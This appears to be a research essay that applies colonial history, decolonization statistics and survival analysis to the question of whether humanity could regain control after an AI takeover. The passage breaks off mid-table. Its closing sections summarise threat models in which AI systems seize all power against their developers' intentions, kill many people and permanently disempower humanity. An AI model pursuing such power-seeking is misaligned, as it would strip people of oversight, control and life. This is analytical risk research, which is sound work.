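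Some states in Butcher and Griffiths' register ended without being conquered. Nine of the German states share an end date of 18 August 1866, when they signed a treaty that led to the North German Confederation. The people of Lübeck, for example, had not fallen under the rule of a distant and unaccountable power. Any estimate of how often subjugation is permanent that uses the register should exclude such cases from the denominator.

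Fazal treated a state that died and later returned as a new case to avoid hindsight bias, according to Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on her 2004 article. If a researcher in 2000 recorded the Poland of 1918–1939 and the Poland of 1945 onward as one continuous state, Poland would count as having survived 1939, though nobody in 1940 could have known it would return. With separate entries, however, a reader can miss the connection between them. Kinstler describes a dataset in which the Dominican Republic has two entries because the United States occupied it from 1916 to 1924, and in which the countries Germany overran in the Second World War seem to disappear and reappear.

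Separate entries are right for Fazal's question of why states die, and her book covers resurrection in its own chapter. A count of reversals has to link the entries, because the return is the outcome of interest, and someone has to match each new state to the old one by hand. The Balinese kingdom of Gianyar, for example, has three entries in Butcher and Griffiths' register, ending in 1842, 1883 and 1900. Read separately, they record three state deaths, but matching them shows that one kingdom came back twice and did not return after 1900.

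In *State Failure in the Twentieth Century*, Christopher did this kind of matching for 28 states that lost their independence between 1900 and 2000. Fifteen later returned, including six of the eight that fell to colonial expansion. Christopher concludes that it has been "remarkably difficult" to suppress an independent state for good.

Six of the eight states returned, but one of the six is the Congo Free State, which Belgium annexed in 1908 and which Christopher matches to the Congo of 1960. The Free State was the private colony of the Belgian king, Leopold II, and the Congolese had never held any of its sovereignty. The two that never returned, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, were republics of white settlers in southern Africa. Without these three, the rate of recovery is 100 percent, since the remaining five (Korea, Morocco, Ethiopia, Albania and Czechoslovakia) all returned.

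That striking figure comes from a very select group of states. Christopher includes only those with some international recognition in the twentieth century, and the great majority of African and Asian states had already disappeared by 1900. Recognition may itself have helped, because other governments had maps, treaties and sometimes exiled ministers as evidence that Ethiopia or Czechoslovakia had existed, while Bunyoro had no such standing at the United Nations.

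### Settler colonies and destroyed peoples

The United States is a former colony whose independence was a disaster for many of the Native people who lived there. Britain had banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains in 1763, largely to avoid the expense of frontier wars. Dunbar-Ortiz (2019), in the introduction *This Land*, argues that many colonists wanted independence to get that land. Before it had a constitution, the new republic passed the Northwest Ordinance, which Dunbar-Ortiz calls a blueprint for taking the Ohio Country. The Shawnee and their allies had no part in the 1783 peace treaty that assigned their land to the United States. They fought the United States for about a decade and lost most of present-day Ohio in 1795.

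In Australia, likewise, Britain gave up power to the settlers. The constitution of 1901 left "aboriginal natives" out of population counts, and a 1902 law denied most of them the vote in federal elections. Aboriginal Australians were still ruled by others, with the federal government, then in Melbourne, replacing Britain's.

Indigenous citizens of the United States and Australia can now vote, but their position still differs from that of the Asante in Ghana. American tribes have their own governments, courts and police, but the US Congress can limit or override their powers, so the tribes do not have final authority. Indigenous Australians are less than 4 percent of the population and cannot change their constitutional position without the support of other Australians. In 2023 about 60 percent of Australian voters rejected a proposal to create an Indigenous advisory body to parliament. No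 incoming group controls Ghana, and John Kufuor, an Asante, was its president from 2001 to 2009.

A list of conquered peoples that starts from those existing today omits peoples that were destroyed, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland. Their last known member, Shanawdithit, died in 1829, although some Mi'kmaq families claim Beothuk ancestry. Such omissions make regaining sovereignty look more common than it was, and the distortion grows with the number of peoples destroyed. In a hypothetical group of 100 conquered peoples, 40 were destroyed, 30 are still under foreign rule and 30 have regained sovereignty. The rate of reversal is 30 percent, but it rises to 50 percent if the 40 destroyed peoples are left out.

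Counting people instead of peoples has the same problem if the count uses present-day populations, since a destroyed people then has a weight of zero. The weights should come from the population at the time of conquest. The choice of weights also matters for peoples who survived. German forces killed perhaps half to four-fifths of the Herero of South West Africa between 1904 and 1908. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, and the Herero are now a small minority there. A count weighted by current population would record the outcome for those who remain and omit most of the harm.

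People have also given the score "destroyed" too readily. Nineteenth-century writers declared the Aboriginal people of Tasmania extinct in 1876, after a woman named Truganini died. Thousands of Tasmanians with Aboriginal ancestry now identify as a community. For a long time, the supposed extinction was a convenient reason to ignore their claims.

### What changed at independence

Lee and Paine (2019), in *What were the consequences of decolonization?*, tested whether much changed when a territory became sovereign under its own people. They looked at democracy, internal war, government revenue and income per person. Democracy improved before independence, and they found no systematic break in the other three. The figures that follow come from their 2017 working paper, which reached the same conclusions.

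Their sample consists of territories that Western European states had colonized and that became independent between 1945 and 1989, with one observation for each territory in each year from 1941 to 1989. For the outcomes on a continuous scale, the basic model is:

Y(i,t) = α·Y(i,t−1) + β·Independent(i,t) + γ(i) + δ(t) + error

Here Y(i,t) is the outcome in territory i in year t, and Independent is 1 after independence and 0 before. The territory fixed effect, γ(i), is a separate constant for each territory. It removes everything about the territory that does not change, so the model compares independent Ghana with colonial Ghana rather than with India. The year fixed effect, δ(t), removes whatever affected all the territories alike in a given year, such as a world recession. The coefficient β is the change in the first year of independence. Since a fraction α of any change carries over into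 the next year, the long-run effect is β/(1−α). Internal war either breaks out in a given year or does not, so they used a logit model, which estimates the odds that it does.

The democracy index runs from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then fell to 0.276 over the next ten years. Nearly all of the rise came while a European state was still formally in charge. Many colonies had a phase of autonomy in which local leaders ran internal affairs and the ruling power kept defence and foreign policy, as in Ghana from 1954 to 1957. Lee and Paine estimate that autonomy raised the score by 0.33 in the long run, compared with earlier colonial years. After adjusting for worldwide trends, they find that the years after independence were only slightly more democratic than ordinary colonial years, and the difference could be due to chance.

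Dating the return of sovereignty to the start of autonomy is a problem because a ruling power could take autonomy back. In British Guiana, on the north coast of South America, a left-wing party won the elections of 1953. Britain sent troops and suspended the constitution after 133 days. Final authority had stayed in London throughout, even if it was less visible there.

Ruling powers also chose when to leave, and they may have left the most promising colonies first, or the most troublesome. Lee and Paine tried to address this problem by looking at colonies where local events did not set the date of independence. One group was France's 13 larger colonies in sub-Saharan Africa that became independent in 1960, mainly because the Algerian war had affected French politics. All 13 had voted only two years earlier to stay in the French empire. Another group was 16 minor colonies that became independent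 because a bigger neighbour had done so. The results were much the same.

The finding on war, revenue and income is a null result, and people can easily read too much into it. For the outbreak of internal war, the estimate is −0.344 with a standard error of 0.645, so the 95 percent interval runs from an 80 percent fall in the odds of a new war to odds about two and a half times as high. The data are consistent with independence having made these countries much more peaceful or much more violent.

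The income estimate is more precise, with a first-year effect between −1.3 and +1.4 percent. But small effects accumulate in this kind of model. If nine-tenths of each year's change carried over into the next, roughly as with the democracy scores, the long-run interval would range from about 12 percent poorer to 15 percent richer. An average near zero can also result from large gains in some countries and large losses in others.

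The comparison is with late colonial rule, when ruling powers were spending more on their colonies and holding more elections there. Lee and Paine got similar results with data going back to 1919 and to 1815, but they say their method cannot show what these places would have been like if nobody had colonized them.

*Lost Decades*, by Bates, Coatsworth and Williamson, gives a gloomier account of about half a century of instability, conflict and stagnation after independence, both in Latin America from the 1820s and in Africa from around 1960. This need not contradict Lee and Paine, because these problems may have begun before independence, especially if their causes were already present under colonial rule.

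None of the four outcomes measures sovereignty, because a people can govern itself badly and still govern itself. Englebert (2009) argues in *The Resilience of the African State* that most states in sub-Saharan Africa have brought their people little development, yet these states have endured. Marking them as still subjugated because they are poor would be a mistake. The more serious doubt is whether poverty and outside pressure left their governments with much to decide.

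### Neocolonialism

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, thought that independence often failed to restore sovereignty. In *Neo-Colonialism* (1965) he argued that a state could have all the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders directed its economy and, through the economy, its politics. Ruth First, a South African journalist and campaigner against apartheid, asked in *The Colonial Sediment* how complete a revolution independence had been, given that Africans had received power through virtually unchanged institutions. She was writing when many of these states were less than ten years old.

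According to Jansen and Osterhammel's *Decolonization* (2017), some officials in the ruling powers expected the new states to be grateful for years of colonial "partnership" and to stay close to their former rulers, though this seldom happened.

The argument is strongest for France's former colonies in Africa. Most of them kept the CFA franc, a currency that France created in 1945 and tied to its own. France guaranteed that members could convert it, and in return they deposited a large part of their foreign reserves with the French Treasury. In January 1994, after pressure from France and the International Monetary Fund, the currency lost half its value against the French franc overnight. Many of the African governments had resisted devaluation for years.

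France also kept troops in several of these countries. When soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, Léon M'ba, in February 1964, French forces flew in and put him back in office within about two days. Gabon's government arguably did not hold final authority over its internal affairs that week.

The reply is that formal sovereignty gave governments powers no colony had, and that they used them. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956 and kept it despite an invasion by Britain, France and Israel. Algeria took majority control of French oil companies on its soil in 1971. Mali left the CFA franc in 1962 and rejoined in 1984. Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, former Spanish and Portuguese colonies, chose to adopt the currency long after independence, which would be odd if it were simply a means of French control. Several former colonies have also demanded that French troops leave, which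 no colony could have done, and the troops left Mali in 2022, Niger in 2023, and Chad and Senegal in 2025.

Using these powers could bring retaliation. In 1958 Guinea became the only French territory in Africa to vote for immediate independence. France withdrew its officials and aid almost at once and had much of the officials' equipment removed or wrecked. Guinea then issued its own currency and turned to the Soviet bloc for help, while Gabon stayed close to France. *Ce Qui Reste*, Tietz's thesis on these two countries, sets out the scholarly disagreement over whether so many states have done poorly because of continued dependence on former rulers or because of the failings of African leaders and institutions. Guinea doesn't fit either explanation neatly, since it broke with France more sharply than almost any other colony and remained poor, under a very repressive government of its own.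 It is still fairly clear evidence of sovereignty, because France could punish Guinea for breaking away but could not reverse the decision.

Trade offers a broader test. If independence was only formal, a former colony should have kept trading mainly with its former ruler. In *The Erosion of Colonial Trade Linkages after Independence* (2010), Keith Head, Thierry Mayer and John Ries used data on trade between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2006 to estimate how independence changed trade, after accounting for the countries' size, distance and similar factors. Trade with the former ruler changed little in the short run but had fallen by about 65 percent after four decades. Where the separation was hostile, trade dropped sharply right away.

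The trade evidence partly supports each side. In the first years after independence, trade with the former ruler remained intact, as Nkrumah described. By the 1990s the typical former colony traded much less with its old ruler, which doesn't fit a system of control that renews itself. However, trade with third countries also fell, by about 20 percent, so some of the decline was a general loss of trade rather than a turn toward new partners. Head, Mayer and Ries also suspect that the decline came from the loss of trading capital, such as business contacts and familiarity, which can fade without any government decision. These results are averages across all former colonies, so we can infer little from them about Gabon.

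Neocolonialism is best treated as a claim about particular countries in particular years, to be checked against what their governments could do. Countries that were never colonies must also be able to pass the test. Belgium does not issue its own currency and has foreign troops on its soil, so a definition of sovereignty that excludes Belgium for those reasons is no longer measuring the effects of colonial rule.

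### A scoring scale

The scale below scores a people at a given end date.

| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | No community survives that could hold or claim sovereignty | The Beothuk since 1829 |
| Still ruled | A distant state or a settler state has final authority over the people | Kanaks in New Caledonia, the Shawnee in the United States |
| Absorbed | Foreign rule has ended and the people share in governing a larger country, but do not have their own state back | The Asante in Ghana |
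| Formally sovereign | The people have a recognized state, but an outside power can still overrule it on major questions | Egyptians in 1939 |
| Effectively sovereign | The people have a recognized state that can defy its former ruling power and make the decision stick | Moroccans today |

The table of ten territories lists Egypt in 1939 as a "no", but "formally sovereign" would be a better label. Egypt was sovereign in law, although British troops could still force a change of government there.

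The scale combines two questions, which doesn't always work. The Fang, the largest people in Gabon, were absorbed into a state that was itself only formally sovereign in 1964. Such cases should get the lower score, with a note on the state. Somaliland was independent for five days in 1960 before it merged with Somalia, and it has governed itself since 1991, but very few governments recognize it. Sovereignty as defined here includes recognition, so its people would still score as absorbed. Researchers more interested in control than in legal status could follow Lemke, whose recent book on state death, according to PRIO's description, includes unrecognized contenders like Somaliland alongside recognized states.

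"Absorbed" should count as a reversal if the claim is that foreign rule ends, but not if the claim is that conquered societies get back what they had. This choice can matter as much as the end date. As of 2026, for example, the Beothuk have been destroyed, and the Shawnee, the Noongar of Western Australia and the Kanaks are still under foreign rule. The Asante, the Baganda of Buganda and the Balinese have been absorbed, while Moroccans, Cambodia's Khmer and Koreans have sovereign states, two in the Koreans' case. These ten peoples were chosen to illustrate the scale and are not a representative sample. Among them, the rate of reversal is 30 percent if a people must have its own state back and 60 percent if absorption counts. Counting the territories where they lived would give 90 percent, because all except New Caledonia are now sovereign states or parts of one.

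## Handling cases that were still open when the count stopped

The score "still ruled" describes a people's position on the end date, not what happens to them afterwards. By the dates in the ten-territory table, Angola had been under Portuguese rule for 363 years at the end of 1939. A score of "permanent loss" would have been a forecast, and it would have been wrong, because Angola became independent 36 years later.

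Statisticians would call Angola in 1939 a censored case, meaning that its outcome had not yet occurred when observation stopped. Such cases are common in medical research. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of 825 women in Edinburgh diagnosed with ovarian cancer between 1990 and 1999. When follow-up ended in December 2000, 550 of them had died. It would be wrong to record the other 275 as cured, since some had been diagnosed only a year earlier. The researchers knew only a minimum survival time for each of these women.

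The correct entry for Angola in 1939 is "at least 363 years of rule". Counting all eight territories still ruled in 1939 as permanent losses ignores this, and it turned out to be wrong for seven of them. Leaving them out because their outcome is unknown ignores it too. Only Egypt and Australia are then left, which suggests that every colony gains self-government, after about 77 years on average.

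New Caledonia, under French rule for 173 years, is the only one of the ten cases that is still open, or censored, today. Becker's list of sovereign states has no censored cases, and neither does Hensel's *The ICOW Colonial History Data Set*, which covers states that belonged to the Correlates of War system between 1816 and 2018.

Destroyed peoples should keep the score "destroyed" rather than be treated as censored, because their outcome is known and final. Clark and colleagues explain that the standard methods work only if the cases that drop out have the same prospects as those that remain. The Beothuk dropped out of the record because no community survived, so treating them as censored would assume that they were as likely to regain sovereignty after 1829 as any other conquered people.

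### The hazard and the survival curve

Survival analysis is a group of methods for data with censored cases. Political scientists usually call it event history analysis, and *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey, 2010) mentions the fall of cabinets as one use. Survival analysis is based on two quantities. The hazard is the chance that colonial rule ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The survival function, S(t), is the share of colonies still under rule after t years.

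The usual way to estimate S(t) is the Kaplan–Meier formula:

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every duration tᵢ up to t

Each tᵢ is a length of rule at which at least one colony became free, dᵢ is the number freed at that length, and nᵢ is the number still ruled and under observation just before it. The fraction dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the hazard at that duration, and 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ is the share of those colonies that remained under rule. S(t) is the product of these shares up to t, because a colony must remain under rule at each tᵢ to reach the next. A censored colony counts in nᵢ while it is under observation, then leaves the calculation without changing S(t).

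With the count stopped at the end of 1939, only two of the ten territories had left colonial rule. Egypt left after 40 years, when all ten were still in the calculation, so S(t) falls to 9/10. Australia was next, after 113 years. Six territories had been censored by then (Vietnam at 52 years, DR Congo at 54, Ghana at 65, India at 82, New Caledonia at 86 and Algeria at 91). That left only Australia, Indonesia and Angola in the calculation, so S(t) falls to 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, and stays there. The table compares this with the same calculation with the count stopped today.

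| Years of rule | Territory freed | nᵢ, stopping in 1939 | S(t), stopping in 1939 | nᵢ, stopping today | S(t), stopping today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Egypt | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| 67 | Vietnam | – | 90% | 9 | 80% |
| 75 | DR Congo | – | 90% | 8 | 70% |
| 83 | Ghana | – | 90% | 7 | 60% |
| 90 | India | – | 90% | 6 | 50% |
| 113 | Australia | 3 | 60% | 5 | 40% |
| 114 | Algeria | – | 60% | 4 | 30% |
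| 326 | Indonesia | – | 60% | 2 | 15% |
| 399 | Angola | – | – | 1 | 0% |

In the 1939 calculation, 90 percent of colonies are still under rule after a century, compared with half in today's. A forecaster in 1939 who handled the censored cases correctly would therefore still have made a large error.

The error came from the assumption about what censored colonies would face next. The 1939 curve shows no events between 91 and 113 years of rule. The only evidence for this came from the three territories that were old enough: Angola from about 1667 to 1689, Indonesia from about 1714 to 1736, and Australia in the late nineteenth century. The formula applies their experience to Algeria in the 1940s and 1950s, which would be reasonable if the hazard depended on a colony's age and did not change from century to century.

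The zero at the bottom of the last column is also misleading, because New Caledonia is still under French rule. The curve reaches zero whenever the longest-observed case ends in an event, and here the last two steps depend on two territories. For this reason, Clark and colleagues suggest cutting such curves off before the end. Start dates also affect the results. Dating British rule in India from 1803, Becker's average date, instead of 1857 raises the time by which half the territories were free from 90 years to 113.

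### The calendar and the age of a colony

Becker's counts and the 17 territories still on the UN list are enough to estimate the hazard for different periods. Each figure in the last column is the constant yearly chance of ending that would produce the number of endings in that period.

| Period | Under rule at the start | Endings | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 112 | 6 | 0.2% |
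| 1939–1950 | 110 | 11 | 1.0% |
| 1950–1975 | 99 | 68 | 4.5% |
| 1975–2026 | 31 | 14 | 1.2% |

The six endings in the first period are Egypt, Iraq and the four dominions. New mandates joined the list in those years, so subtracting the six endings from the first row does not give the second. The figures are rough, but the hazard was about twenty times as high after 1950 as between the world wars. Half the colonies would have become free in three centuries at the interwar rate, compared with about fifteen years at the later rate.

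In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, the sociologist Strang (1991) estimated the rate of decolonization in the Western overseas empires by historical date and by the age of the dependency, without assuming that either relationship had a particular shape. The rate varied a great deal with the date and hardly at all with age.

The ten territories fit this pattern. Seven of them left colonial rule within 28 years, between 1947 and 1975, although foreign rule in those seven had begun over a span of 311 years, from 1576 in Angola to 1887 in Vietnam. Angola had the longest history of foreign rule and was the last to become independent, while Indonesia had the second longest and was the second to become independent.

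Strang took the result as evidence that the causes of decolonization lay mainly outside the colony. An old theory held that colonies mature, and Strang's encyclopedia entry *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization* quotes its best-known image, of colonies as fruit that falls from the tree when ripe. If that were right, the hazard should rise with age, and if foreign rule became more secure as people got used to it, the hazard should fall. Strang found that the hazard neither rose nor fell with age. Outside causes here include the ruling power's own politics as well as world events such as the rise of a dominant state, anticolonial ideas and the example of other colonies.

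An earlier study by Strang, *From Dependency to Sovereignty* (1990), covered 1870 to 1987 and tested specific causes. Wimmer and Feinstein summarize its findings in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010). Colonies were more likely to become independent when a single state dominated the world, after the UN General Assembly adopted its anticolonial declaration in 1960, and when other colonies in the same empire had already left. They were less likely to become independent when their ruling power had a strong navy. The 1991 study found a further effect from the number of colonies already independent anywhere in the world.

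Wimmer and Feinstein then made their own estimates for 145 of today's states. They used a logit model, like the one Lee and Paine used for internal war, with one observation per territory per year from 1816 until the territory became a nation-state. Becoming a nation-state is a broader event than decolonization, because it includes the breakup of land empires such as the Ottoman and the transformation of independent monarchies. The following figures come from their fullest model.

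| Factor | Effect on the yearly odds of becoming a nation-state |
|---|---|
| Each new nation-state in the neighbourhood in the past five years | +67% |
| Each new nation-state in the same empire in the past five years | +13% |
| Each war in the territory in the past year | +62% |
| Each war elsewhere in the empire in the past year | +35% |
| A national organization exists | about three times as high |
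| Each further year since the first such organization | +0.7% |

The underlying hazard in the model was flat until the Second World War and rose sharply afterwards, even after adjusting for these factors. In another version with separate effects for different periods, the estimated odds in 1956–1965 were about 12 times those in 1816–1820, though with a very wide margin of error.

They agree with Strang about the timing but are more cautious about the reasons. A jump in the hazard after 1945 could reflect the UN, American power, world economic growth or the declining popularity of empire in Britain and France, and a variable for the period cannot separate these. They found no support for Strang's worldwide diffusion effect once they allowed for time trends, although decolonization seemed to spread by example among neighbours and within empires.

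The last two rows of the table also complicate the claim that causes were external. Nationalist organizations grew up inside the colonies, and the odds rose slowly with the years since the first one appeared, by about 42 percent over half a century. But the first organization could appear after 40 years of foreign rule or after 300, so a process inside the colony can matter a good deal without linking the hazard to the length of rule. Even Strang's encyclopedia entry traces the pressure for independence in every case to the colony itself.

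A flat hazard can also hide change in individual colonies. If some colonies are easier to free than others, the easier ones leave first, and the older groups increasingly consist of the harder ones. This lowers the average hazard at high ages and could offset an improvement in each colony's own chances. Strang's result shows that a colony's age was a poor guide to when it would become free, but it does not rule out a gradual build-up toward independence inside the colony.

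Much older empires show a similar pattern. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) reports a study by Arbesman of 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, in which an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Kemp notes that the study omits some empires of the period and all empires after 600. The end of an ancient empire also differs from decolonization, because its subjects often passed to another empire.

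If age makes no difference, time under rule does not itself bring freedom nearer. A people ruled for 300 years is not "due" for independence, any more than a coin that has landed tails ten times is due to land heads. What matters is the hazard in each year to come. The chance of still being under rule after T years is

S(T) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. If the hazard always stays above some minimum, however low, S(T) eventually approaches zero and rule is almost certain to end. But the hazard can also fall. Suppose it is 1 percent a year for ten years, then half a percent for the next ten, and halves again every decade. The chance of ever becoming free is then only about 18 percent, however long the wait. If the hazard is zero, the wait achieves nothing, and this is what lock-in means in these terms.

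Where colonial rule still existed, its chance of ending in any given year was low for centuries, then rose steeply for about three decades. Whether a similar rise would ever occur under another kind of rule depends on what caused this one. The colonial record therefore cannot support the claim that all domination ends if one waits long enough.

### How many observations a wave is worth

Clark and colleagues state that the Kaplan–Meier method assumes events occur independently. This normally holds for deaths among cancer patients, but the estimates for neighbours and empires suggest that it does not hold for colonies becoming independent. Wimmer and Feinstein give the example of Ghana, which became independent sooner because rebellions in Kenya and Malaya had made Britain less willing to hold on to its possessions. According to Strang's entry, 33 African colonies became independent between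 1957 and 1966. A single coup in Lisbon in April 1974 led to the independence of Angola, Mozambique and three smaller Portuguese colonies in Africa within about nineteen months.

Survey statisticians have a simple formula for how much information related cases contain. If n cases belong to one cluster, and the correlation between the outcomes of any two is ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Of the 110 territories under rule in 1939, 79 were free by the end of 1975, or 72 percent. If all 110 were independent, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. With a correlation of only 0.05 they are worth about 17 cases, and the margin is 21 points. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth about five, and the margin is 40 points, which is too wide to be of much use. Nobody can measure ρ from a single wave, because that would require seeing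 how outcomes varied across several waves.

Standard corrections deal with only part of this problem. Wimmer and Feinstein adjust their margins of error because each territory contributes many years of data. That adjustment does not cover shocks that hit many territories in the same year, although their variables for wars, recent independences and time trends account for some of these shocks.

The number of waves of decolonization may be the better sample size, and there have been few. Strang's entry places virtually all the decolonization of Western overseas empires in two periods, one in the Americas from roughly 1776 to 1825 and one in the mid-twentieth century. Klose (2014), in *Decolonization and Revolution*, distinguishes four phases between 1776 and 1991, ending with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

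Independence in the Americas also came in a cluster. The revolution in Britain's thirteen colonies served as a model for later ones, the French Revolution set off the slave revolt in Haiti, and Napoleon's invasion of Spain and Portugal cut their American colonies off from Europe. Most of these colonies had to fight for independence. According to Strang's entry, Brazil largely avoided war because it was several times richer and more populous than Portugal.

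This wave, though, probably can't serve as a second observation of the same thing. Settlers and their descendants led nearly all the American revolutions, whereas in the twentieth century settler minorities generally opposed independence because it threatened their privileges. Mexico's case closes in 1821 if we count territories, but if we count peoples, the case of the Mexica was still open. Even Haiti is an awkward example of reversal, because the people who won power there were mostly Africans and their descendants whom the French had enslaved. The island's original inhabitants had largely died out under Spanish rule.

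A forecaster who stopped the count in 1825 would also have been wrong, but in the opposite direction from one who stopped in 1939. The remaining overseas empires grew for another century after 1825, but because most of the American mainland had just become independent, the forecaster would naturally have expected them to lose their colonies too. The historian Cooper (2024) argues that empires revived and took new forms between the two waves of decolonization, and that only the second wave damaged the idea of empire itself. On this reading, only one wave has been of the kind that matters most for a count of reversals among colonized majorities overseas, with the Soviet collapse as a possible second.

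### Sovereignty lost a second time

Independence may not be final either. If we measure how long former colonies stay sovereign after independence, every one that is sovereign today is a censored case. Ghana's sovereignty has lasted at least 69 years, just as colonial rule in Angola had lasted at least 363 years by 1939.

The Baltic states show how badly a single end date can misrepresent such histories. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were part of the Russian Empire in 1914 and independent from 1918 until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. They regained independence in 1991. At the four end dates they count as ruled, free, ruled and free, so moving the end date from 1939 to 1975 makes their record look worse.

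East Timor declared independence from Portugal on 28 November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. A dataset of European empires shows foreign rule ending there in 1975, but the East Timorese did not govern themselves until after the Indonesian army left in 1999. Such cases need linked entries, like those for the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar.

Wimmer and Feinstein found 24 territories that became nation-states more than once. Several of these, including Colombia and the successors of Yugoslavia, first became independent as part of a larger state that later broke up, so the figure is not a count of reconquests. Their results were almost the same when they counted only each territory's first transition. Their list left out places such as Tibet, Western Sahara and southern Sudan, which they acknowledged might become nation-states one day. South Sudan became independent in 2011, the year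 after they published.

Former overseas colonies have rarely lost their independence again. Strang's entry describes the states that emerged from decolonization as strikingly stable, with few recolonized or annexed. The 79 countries that left European rule between 1939 and 1975 have been independent for about 64 years on average, or some 5,000 country-years in total. Kuwait, which Iraq annexed for seven months in 1990 and 1991, is the clearest case of a second loss, and East Timor is another if its nine days of declared independence count. One or two losses in 5,000 country-years gives a rough rate of at most 0.04 percent a year, or about 4 percent a century.

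There is as much reason to doubt that rate as the low hazard of 1914 to 1939, because all 5,000 country-years come from one period, in which the same rules against conquest protected every state. If those rules weakened, many states would become less safe at the same time. *Decolonization as Moment and Process* judges that foreign rule's loss of legitimacy is probably irreversible, but the evidence covers only a few decades.

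Cooper (2025), in *Decolonizing Decolonization*, is less confident and describes "reimperialization", the rebuilding of empire under new conditions. The main example is Russia, which took over two provinces of Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Cooper compares Russia's killings and its forced Russification of Ukrainian children to the extremes of European colonization. But colonial powers usually wanted to exploit the people they ruled, whereas Russia's stated goal, in his account, is to eliminate Ukraine as a state and Ukrainians as a distinct people. If Russia succeeded, the case would score closer to "destroyed" than to "still ruled".

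Ukraine's place in a count of colonies is open to question. Cooper notes that the Russian Empire denied rights to Russians as well as to other peoples, that its ruling elite came from many ethnic groups, and that "deimperialization" might describe the events of 1989 to 1991 better than "decolonization". A researcher who excludes Ukraine on those grounds should also leave out the independences of 1991, since otherwise the count would include the gains from the Soviet collapse but omit the later losses. The result also depends on the units counted. If the units are whole states, Georgia and Ukraine are recorded as sovereign, and the territory Russia has taken from them does not appear.

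## Matching the end date to the claim about AI

The right end date depends on the claim about AI. People who warn of an AI takeover may mean that AI would destroy humanity, that many people would die, that people would live under AI rule for a long time, or that humanity would never regain control. The table pairs each claim with its closest colonial counterpart.

| Claim about AI | Colonial counterpart | When to score it |
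|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | A people with no surviving community, such as the Beothuk | At the latest date available |
| Many people die | Deaths from conquest and foreign rule, such as those of the Herero | As a running total up to the latest date |
| People live under AI rule for a long time | The years that people lived under foreign rule | As a running total until rule ends |
| Humanity never regains control | Peoples whose sovereignty never returned | At the latest date, with peoples still under rule as open cases |

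### Deaths and destruction

Moving the end date later can only add cases of destruction, because a destroyed people cannot come back. The usual error is to stop too early. A count ending in 1800 would have included the Beothuk among the survivors, but their last known member died in 1829.

A window of fixed length can cause the same error. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human dies because of it within 300 years. A 300-year window for the Beothuk that starts with John Cabot's voyage in 1497 ends in 1797, when some of them were still alive, but one that starts with the first English colony on Newfoundland in 1610 includes their destruction.

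Every destroyed people had neighbours who survived, so the colonial record contains nothing like human extinction. The share of conquered peoples who were destroyed is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity.

The right measure of deaths short of extinction is a running total, which cannot fall as the end date moves later. Comparing populations at two dates is a poor substitute because later births can hide the deaths. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 80 percent or more in the century after Cortés landed, yet Mexico has several times as many people today as it had in 1519.

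Greenblatt assumes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die, averaged across the possible outcomes, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 percent. That average combines the 25 percent chance of extinction with the death of about 35 percent of people if humanity survives (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5). Some deaths would come from the takeover itself, but the largest source in his estimate is the industrial expansion that follows. A count that stopped when the AI systems took power would miss most of those later deaths.

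He expects survivors mainly because keeping people alive would burden the AI systems very little, probably delaying their expansion by less than a month. Even a slight motive to spare people could be enough. One commenter agreed with the logic but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction far more likely.

This disagreement is only about whether humanity survives a takeover. Greenblatt estimates that humanity would survive about three-quarters of takeovers but lose power in all of them. He notes that AI systems with a very weak motive to preserve people might keep them in a shelter while boiling the oceans.

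### What survivors could lose

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss that survivors might suffer. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization. Disenfranchisement is the closest to both disempowerment as defined here and a colonized people's loss of sovereignty.

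These losses can end at different times. After the killings of 1904 to 1908, German law barred the Herero from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission, which is close to incapacitation. Many Herero began to rebuild their herds after South Africa drove out the Germans in 1915, but they had no real say in governing the territory until 1990. A count ending in 1939 would show a partial recovery of their herds but no recovery of political power.

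Domination can also be hard to date. Bales distinguishes the ability to control people from the use of that ability, and concentrates on its use. In 1939, for example, Britain could force a change of government in Egypt, but it did not do so until 1942. The Egyptians were dominated in 1939 if the ability alone counts as domination, but this is much less clear if only its use counts.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on strong assumptions, particularly that some AI systems would pursue goals covering vast scales and long periods. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that disempowerment in several of his senses could fall well short of existential catastrophe. The severity depends partly on how long the disempowerment lasts.

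### Years lived under rule

If the claim is that people would suffer under AI rule, the natural measure is the number of years they live under it. One person living under foreign rule for one year is a person-year, and the total up to an end date T is

L(T) = N(1) + N(2) + … + N(T)

where N(t) is the number of people under rule in year t. British India, including Burma, had perhaps 230 million people in 1857, 304 million in 1913 and around 400 million in the 1940s. These figures give the following rough totals.

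| End date | Under British rule? | Person-years under rule since 1857 |
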